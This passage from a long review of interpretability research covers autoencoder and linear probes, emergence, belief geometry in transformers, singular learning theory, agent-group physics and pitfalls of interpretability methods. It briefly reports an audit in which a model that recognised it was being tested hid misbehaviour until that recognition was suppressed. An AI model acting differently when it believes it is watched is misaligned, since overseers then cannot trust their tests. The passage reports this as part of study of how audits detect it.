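The ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single autoencoder entry could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity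 scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar examples than one trained on the original activity, but less than 0.003 lower on familiar ones.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the autoencoders.

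The results disheartened Smith and colleagues but were not enough on their own to make them change direction. They also considered several negative results from other groups. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets. Smith and colleagues report that the autoencoder probes did better only rarely, when many training labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering a model's output.

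The DeepMind team therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool. It did not lower the priority of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, although one version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article says it did.

These results are evidence against one way of dividing up a model's activity. They are weaker evidence against looking for mechanisms, because detecting a harmful request does not require knowing how the model processes it. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder would have performed best. "Harmful intent" may be a human category that the model does not use, in which case a faithful list of the model's concepts would not include it. Still, the method that performed best resembles the one Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which is to choose a concept and then find a direction for it across many neurons.

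### Later results and the use of interpretability in audits

The positive results for sparse autoencoders are mostly narrow. Kantamneni and Engels list three: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and stopping a model from producing a certain kind of code. Each comes from a study of a single example, and the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour. Anthropic reported in notes on its Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features could compete with ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests about biological weapons. But it added that using features makes the classifier much more complicated, and that ordinary probes may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

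Smith and colleagues see more promise in exploration, where the researcher does not know in advance what to look for, and name debugging and auditing as possible uses. The best-documented use in an audit is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weakening the model's recognition that it was being tested exposed misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed. Simple steering proved more effective than complex methods in that case, according to a summary of Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

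On practical tasks, the record since 2025 mostly favours simple directions over detailed decompositions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But their verdict that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far unless practical use is the only return that counts. Circuit research explained how models complete "ABABA", and later work on introspection gave evidence that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on separate mechanisms. A reading vector for either ability would not have explained how it works. It remains hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders recover a model's real features because, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, nobody has a list of the true features for comparison.

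### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on emergence, the idea that a whole has properties its parts lack, to argue that high-level study is often enough. Complexity scientists define emergence more strictly, which leads to a different conclusion. For Krakauer and colleagues, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that a new, shorter description can still predict what the system will do, whether or not anything changes suddenly. In fluid dynamics, for instance, pressure and other bulk quantities "screen off" the individual molecules, meaning that also knowing the molecules' positions would add almost nothing to the prediction.

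They list five conditions and use the term when at least some of them hold:

1. *Scaling*: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. *Criticality*: the system reorganises rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
3. *Compression*: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
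4. *Novel bases*: it finds a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build descriptions of many different things.
5. *Generalisation*: abilities it gained on one task help it with different ones.

Many AI researchers mean something else by emergence. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80% right.

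Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. If p rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 1% to 13% to 66%. The model's accuracy on each digit has improved at a constant rate, but its score leaps on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some reported jumps became smooth under more continuous measures, though other researchers question how many abilities this explains.

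Neither side of that debate has settled whether the abilities are emergent as Krakauer and colleagues define the term. A sudden jump in performance might occur when training adds the last missing piece of a program it has built up bit by bit, even if the whole has no simpler description. Performance might also improve smoothly while the system undergoes a real reorganisation. Krakauer and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a trained system's abilities are emergent, so researchers need to find out what that behaviour corresponds to "under the hood".

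One of their candidates comes from interpretability, where researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like compression, because the model seems to summarise a long list of moves as a position. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call it emergence because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it. More interventions on the model's internals could help resolve both doubts.

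Complexity science therefore gives researchers a reason to look inside networks. The examples of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues take from other knowledge-in systems all pair a large-scale pattern with a local mechanism. Flocks avoid obstacles together, for instance, because each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. Knowing only the flock's path would not be enough to show emergence. The internal evidence could be a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, since either could provide a shorter description. But researchers would have to show that the pattern screens off the details, which is a more demanding test than showing that a reading vector classifies sentences correctly.

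There may also be no short description to find. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system that absorbs enough detail from its environment may match that detail piece by piece, without forming a coarse model of it. Both the top-down approach and the search for simple circuits would then fail.

### Are language models intelligent?

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They take emergent intelligence to mean using compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. In September 2025, they saw "little reason" to expect language models to be intelligent. They expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed people's, but in the way a calculator's do. They argued that a gifted mathematician does "more with less" and is much closer to an analogy-making system than to a collection of calculators.

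Mathematics has since become a hard example for them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. According to Alpöge, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the search began with a simpler kind of problem, he steered it towards a setting where he might combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

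A calculator does not make suggestions of that kind, so the comparison now looks badly dated. The "more with less" standard is harder to apply, because Alpöge supplied at least part of the analogy and the proof is very long. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But a long proof can come from a compact idea, and Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence by how a system solves problems internally. To find out whether Claude met their standard, someone would have to study what happened inside the model as it made the suggestion.

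## What have methods from physics and complexity science found in neural networks?

To show that a network has formed a compact internal description of its data, complexity scientists first need to know what that description would look like. For simple kinds of data, they can work this out with computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of predicting chaotic systems. Researchers use other methods from physics to study how networks change during training, how to choose training settings, and how groups of AI agents behave. Most of the findings about what happens inside networks come from very small models. Some of the work required experts from two fields, though a textbook technique was sometimes enough.

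### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The data in these experiments come from hidden Markov models, which are imaginary machines with a few hidden states. At each step the machine emits a symbol and then moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols has to infer the state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the observer needs a probability for each state and must revise these probabilities after every symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for doing so:

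η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

Here η is the list of current probabilities (the belief), and T(x) is a matrix for the observed symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a machine has two states. State 1 emits A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and state 2 does the reverse. After each symbol, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9. The matrix for A has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), where 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9. An observer who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees an A multiplies this belief by the matrix and gets (0.37, 0.13). The two entries add up to 0.5, the probability of seeing an A, and dividing them by 0.5 gives the new belief, (0.74, 0.26). A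 second A gives (0.538, 0.106), which becomes (0.835, 0.165) after dividing by the sum. If a B follows, the probability of state 1 drops to 0.547.

A belief about two states can be drawn as a point on a line, and a belief about three states as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

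Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3. It had four layers and represented each position in the sequence with 64 numbers. They then fed it every possible input sequence, recorded its activity a, and calculated the correct belief b for each. Linear regression found the matrix W and the constants c that minimise the average squared error in

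b ≈ Wa + c

W converts the 64 numbers into three probabilities. When the researchers plotted these as points in the triangle, the predicted fractal appeared.

Regression on many numbers can produce a pattern by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. The pattern also developed gradually during training.

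Another process emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on both. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. The network represented these states differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Distinguishing these states is useful even for a network trained only to predict the next symbol, because states that give the same prediction now may lead to different predictions later.

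This kind of regression is ordinary probing, which NLP researchers had used for years. The new part was knowing which shape to look for, which required expertise in computational mechanics. Two members of the team, Sarah Marzen and Paul Riechers, had published on the theory before they studied transformers.

### Does the network use these beliefs?

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown that the network represents beliefs but had not tested whether it uses them to carry out the updates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the same trained network. They shifted its activity along the directions that ordinary regression had found, as if to change its belief, and compared its predictions with those the new belief implied. The shifts had almost no effect.

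The explanation lies in how regression distributes its weights. For each independent direction of activity, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov measures how closely activity in that direction follows the belief, σ² is how much the activity varies, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty, so λ is 0. If activity in some direction hardly varies, σ² is tiny, and even a trace of covariance produces a huge weight. In this network, a single direction with almost no variation received about 92% of the probe's weight.

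Adding a penalty solved most of the problem. The penalty that worked best for steering reduced the error in the network's steered predictions from 0.214 to 0.002, but it also made the probe about 40 times less accurate at reading the beliefs and visibly distorted its picture of the triangle. The network therefore seems to use something close to the beliefs that complexity science predicted, which is a stronger result than the original one. But a standard interpretability test showed that the near-perfect picture depended on activity the network mostly ignores.

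Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, had already asked how a transformer could calculate such beliefs. The update rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but attention processes all positions in parallel. They proposed that attention starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far, with smaller corrections for older symbols.

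In the two-state example, one A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.24. An A one step earlier raises it by only 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the state may have changed since. Adding both corrections to 0.5 gives 0.932, but the correct answer is 0.835. Attention alone should therefore produce the wrong pattern, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that it did in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. After attention, the activity formed the wrong fractal, which the next part of the layer corrected. They also predicted how quickly attention falls with distance. In the network they describe in most detail, it should shrink to 55% with each step back, and the measured values were close to this. The study needed both fields, because computational mechanics supplied the target and circuit analysis showed how the network approximates it.

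A small network may not need to track beliefs explicitly, though. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a different three-state process. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Belief tracking and this kind of linear prediction may be much the same mechanism described differently. If old symbols matter little, a weighted sum of recent ones will be close to the correct belief, and a probe could read beliefs from a network that only computes the sum.

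### From toy processes to language models

The original experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Ordinary text would need far more states than any network could represent separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, suggest that networks handle this by dividing the world into parts. They combined five independent processes, each with three dimensions, into one unlabelled stream of tokens. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity.

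The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately would lose useful information. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later added more. The experiments used small transformers, but if large models have the same tendency, researchers may be able to study them one part at a time. Co-author Fernando Rosas is affiliated with Imperial College London's Centre for Complexity Science.

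Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, also found this geometry in two kinds of network older than transformers. Some of the processes that generated the training data have a much more compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory, and the networks learned representations of that form. "Quantum" refers only to the mathematics here, since the processes were classical.

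Networks may never reach the ideal beliefs exactly. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The error in the beliefs that a linear probe could read and the error in the networks' predictions both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so training may pass close to them on the way to a slightly different solution.

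In ordinary text nobody knows the hidden states, so there is no correct belief to fit a regression to. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for triangles directly in the language model Gemma 2 9B. The search grouped autoencoder features that point in similar directions and kept 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

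The position also seemed to affect the model's output in only one of the five groups. That group's corners appear to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. It scored 0.419 on the steering test, not far above one random group's 0.358, and the model that judged the texts could not reliably identify texts from one of the corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are weak evidence that large language models represent beliefs in this way.

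Dai and colleagues gave 12 language models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models had no special training for the task, but their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. No single known algorithm matched their behaviour throughout. Dai and colleagues also found simple patterns of activity that affected the predictions, and the patterns differed with the kind of process. A language model may therefore use several methods, and tracking beliefs may be only one of them.

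### Singular learning theory

Computational mechanics describes what a good predictor should represent once it has learned. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is about which solution a system tends toward as it learns. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well but may produce different behavior on new data.

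In *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a group that includes several proponents of the theory explains how it compares solutions. It applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every region of possible weights and updates it as data arrive. The *free energy* F of the region around a solution u is approximately

F ≈ n·L(u) + λ(u)·log n

where n is the number of training examples and L(u) is the average error, or loss, on them. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The *learning coefficient* λ(u) measures how complex the solution is. (It has nothing to do with the penalty λ in regression.) It is low where the region is broad and flat, so that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, and high where the weights have to be more exact.

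Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a learning coefficient 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution's higher loss adds 10 to its free energy, but its lower learning coefficient subtracts 5 × log 1,000 ≈ 35, so it is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 and the lower coefficient subtracts only about 46, so the complex solution is more probable. The switch happens at around 4,200 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider this a danger for AI safety, because a model may learn a simple solution that its developers did not intend even if the intended one fits the data better.

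The formula suggests a way to find stages in training. Researchers save copies of a network as it trains and estimate the learning coefficient of each. If the loss falls while the coefficient rises, the network has probably moved from a simpler solution to a more accurate and more complex one. Researchers can then examine its behaviour and internal parts before and after the change. Studies applying these ideas to small language models found that the models first learn which token tends to follow another, then longer sequences, and later abilities such as completing the pattern "ABABA".

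In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the predicted order directly by training transformers on linear regression problems, in which the network is given several examples of inputs and outputs in its prompt and has to predict the next output. It can learn a general method that works for any such problem, or memorise the problems in its training data. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and then moved to the memorised one, which had the higher. The loss improved steadily while the networks were losing their general method, so tracking the loss alone would not have revealed the change.

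This may not carry over to large models, for several reasons. Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weights and need not end at the most probable solution. The experiment with regression problems suggests that gradient descent can behave like Bayesian learning in a small transformer, but it provides little evidence about frontier models. The formula is also an approximation for large n that holds only under certain technical conditions. And developers now train many models partly by reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions affect the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that this will require further mathematics. They also concede that it is "quite plausible" that the understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

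Singular learning theory came to neural networks through a partnership. *You Are What You Eat* is by researchers in mathematics, statistics and computer science departments and at Timaeus, a research organisation. Watanabe's formula was already available, but applying it meant working out how to estimate the learning coefficient in networks and deciding which changes inside them to compare it with.

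### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, 14 researchers proposed a broader programme. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of how networks train is taking shape, and suggest the name *learning mechanics*. It would resemble branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, because it would predict averages and other summary quantities and leave out most of the detail. They offer five lines of evidence:

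1. *Solvable cases.* Theorists can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. For example, networks without any nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.
2. *Limits.* A network is often easier to analyse if one assumes that it is infinitely wide or deep, just as the ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles.
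3. *Empirical laws.* Some summary quantities follow simple rules. A model's error on new data falls as a power law as its size, its training data or the computation used to train it increases.
4. *Settings.* Researchers can separate and explain the effects of many of the settings that developers choose before training, known as hyperparameters.
5. *Universal behaviour.* Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

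The best example of practical use is in choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Developers usually find a good rate by trial and error, which is very expensive with a large model. They would prefer to search on a narrow model, with few neurons in each layer, and use the result on a wide one. With standard settings this fails, because the best rate falls as the network gets wider.

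A simplified calculation shows why. A neuron adds up contributions from all the neurons in the previous layer. At the start of training the weights are random, so the contributions partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the layer's width (the number of neurons in it). A training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up and grow in proportion to the width. Going from 256 neurons to 4,096 multiplies the initial sum by 4 but the change from a training step by 16. A step size that suits the narrow network is therefore too large for the wide one.

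To correct for this, theorists write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and calculate which exponents c keep training stable and useful as the width approaches infinity. (Here η is the learning rate, not a belief.) They do the same for other settings, such as the size of the initial weights. Every workable choice leads to one of two outcomes. Either the network's internal features stay frozen and only its output changes, or the features keep developing. Since most tasks require a network to learn features, the theory recommends the settings that lead to the second outcome, called the *maximal update parameterisation*. In an experiment with transformers of different widths, the best value of η₀ then stayed nearly the same. Developers can therefore tune it on small, cheap models and use it on full-sized ones.

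Unlike the belief experiments, this result holds for large models. However, the theory concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Theorists also cannot yet predict the exponents of the power laws in the third line of evidence, except in restricted cases. Methods from theoretical physics and mathematics were enough for learning rates, without any knowledge of what the network represents.

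### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to three older sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology. For the ability to continue the pattern "ABABA", physics would explain when it appears in training, biology would identify the attention heads responsible, and psychology would study how the model uses it in conversation. Simon and colleagues expect all three to be necessary, with interpretability connecting the other two.

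On this view, theory and interpretability can make up for each other's weaknesses. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies on human judgement. A mathematical theory would be more exact, but it would probably explain little about meaning, since nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

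Theory could help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues compare this to evolution in biology, where an organ's history helps explain its structure. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific things to explain. The discoveries of induction heads and of the Fourier method for clock-style addition have already led to mathematical work on how networks learn them.

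Theory could also test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without stating them. Computational mechanics has already produced some evidence on each, mainly from the two studies led by Adam Shai:

| Assumption | Meaning | Evidence from small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | A feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity | Trained networks represented beliefs linearly, but someone built a transformer by hand that solves one of the same tasks without doing so |
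| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies a particular part of the network | For the process with three bits, the beliefs did not appear in any one layer, only in all the layers together |
| Sparsity | A feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs | A belief about a process is active on almost every input |
| Compositionality | Complex representations are built from simpler parts | Networks represented five combined processes separately |

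The results on locality and sparsity matter for interpretability because a sparse autoencoder may break up a belief that is always active or miss it altogether. Levinson's search in Gemma depended on an autoencoder. In a trial on a small transformer with known beliefs, the method found all five hidden parts but matched the correct beliefs only moderately well (average R² of 0.61).

Such counterexamples show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in large models. Simon and colleagues want a theory that uses the data and the training process to derive when each assumption holds. They don't have one yet, and they list the formal definition of a feature among their open problems. Their proposal keeps the fields distinct, with each supplying results to the other.

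### Groups of AI agents

Statistical mechanics can also describe many models at once. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 groups of AI agents, usually of 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona, and everyone in a group answered the same question, either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. Over eight rounds, the agents sent one another short messages and revised their opinions. A network determined who could write to whom and labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly.

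The researchers adapted the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets. In a magnet, each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. Here each agent holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1. In the textbook version, the probability that agent i chooses +1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)/T))

where hᵢ is the agent's own leaning, sⱼ is the opinion of neighbour j, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie, which is negative for an unfriendly neighbour. The temperature T measures how random the choice is. Take an agent with no leaning of its own and three friendly neighbours who all hold +1, with ties of strength 1. At a temperature of 2 it agrees with them about 95% of the time, and at a temperature of 10 about 65% of the time. Below a certain critical temperature, agreement spreads and the whole group takes on a definite order.

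El and colleagues used a version of the model with several kinds of tie and estimated their strengths from how the agents' opinions changed. Given only the agents' initial opinions, the model predicted better than the standard alternatives how individual agents would change their minds. It also worked on networks it had not been fitted to. This is close to what complexity scientists mean by emergence, since the group's behaviour can be predicted from a few numbers without information about what happens inside the language models.

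Most groups started with weak opinions and became more decided, which fits the researchers' estimate that the groups were below the critical temperature. On the mathematics problems, discussion made the groups more accurate on average, because wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. On the political statements, discussion often moved the groups politically to the right. A developer who tested each agent only on its own would miss that shift.

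The agents ran on four fairly small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and had only two answers to choose from. Groups of stronger models working on open-ended tasks might behave differently. The study needed no interpretability, and its central equations date from 1925 and 1963, so it mostly borrows an existing tool. In the fitted model, agents with the correct answer influence others the most, which accounts for the gain in accuracy, but the fitted model does not explain why those agents are more persuasive. They may give better reasons, or the other agents may recognise a correct solution. To find out, researchers would have to study the messages or the language models that read them.

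## What goes wrong when interpretability lacks shared standards?

The near-perfect triangle in the belief experiments came mostly from activity that the network barely used. Interpretability has a history of results that looked convincing until someone checked further. Some researchers had no baseline, some looked at only one kind of text, and some used tests so easy that thousands of rival explanations could pass them. People who want interpretability researchers to agree on methods before looking to other fields can cite these failures.

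### Maps that ignored the network

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier, and researchers often judged them by eye. If the map for a photograph of a bird picked out the bird, the method seemed to work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the learning disappears.

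| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would change the output | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, but discarding negative values on the way back through the layers | Map hardly changed, even with all the weights random |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Signs were scrambled, but the bird was still visible |

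In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare this to medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random does not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

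The maps looked sensible because they reproduced the image. In gradient × input, black background pixels have the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. Image networks also pass small filters over the whole picture, and even a random filter responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced strikingly similar pictures.

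However, the result of the check depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced different maps from those of a random network, so it passed. The original failures therefore show that the maps were uninformative in the settings originally tested, but not that the method can never reveal anything about a network.

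### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

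They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automated method. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then given texts with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the feature activates on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

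One possible reason is that random layers preserve some of the structure of text. A word such as "Tuesday" enters the network as the same pattern each time, and random layers turn it into another consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can learn a readable "Tuesday" feature even from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found some support for this. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the standard score did not reflect this difference.

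Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that they find nothing real. NLP researchers had found the same problem with probes in 2018. In 2023, Anthropic researchers compared trained and random networks, but they used one-layer models, and the scores did differ between the two. Heap and colleagues likewise saw a clearer gap in their smallest models than in their largest. Researchers who ran the check only once, on a small model, could have wrongly concluded that the method was reliable at any size.

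### A neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a mistake that a random network would not reveal. The Google researchers looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, to find out what the neuron represented. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

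The researchers then looked for such patterns in four collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activity, so the result for neurons did not confirm that they were meaningful. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

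This happens because sentences with similar content produce similar activity in BERT, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble one another. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators. One annotator found patterns for 56% of the directions, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

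BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity. It did for about 28% of word-neuron pairs in the Quora questions, but only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four text collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Autoencoder features could also appear to have a more stable meaning than they do if researchers interpret them using texts from a single source.

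### Thousands of explanations for one network

Better baselines and wider data would have revealed these errors. But many competing explanations can pass the same demanding causal tests. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense.

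They trained a network so small that they could search it exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "A or B, but not both A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation has to state which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out. The researchers searched in two ways:

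1. *Circuit first.* They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed all the ways to label its neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the neurons' activity.
2. *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the neurons. A match counted only if the outputs agreed after every such change.

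The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The other search found 159 perfect matches, including both algorithms. Most of these explanations contradict one another, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

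XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different circuits can get all four right. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. On a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models should show why.

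Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on what it is for. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some successful interventions are illusions, because they can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive, desirable explanations count as illusions under that definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was that the disputed method still let researchers predict and control the network. An explanation can be good enough for prediction and control and still give a false picture of how the network normally works.

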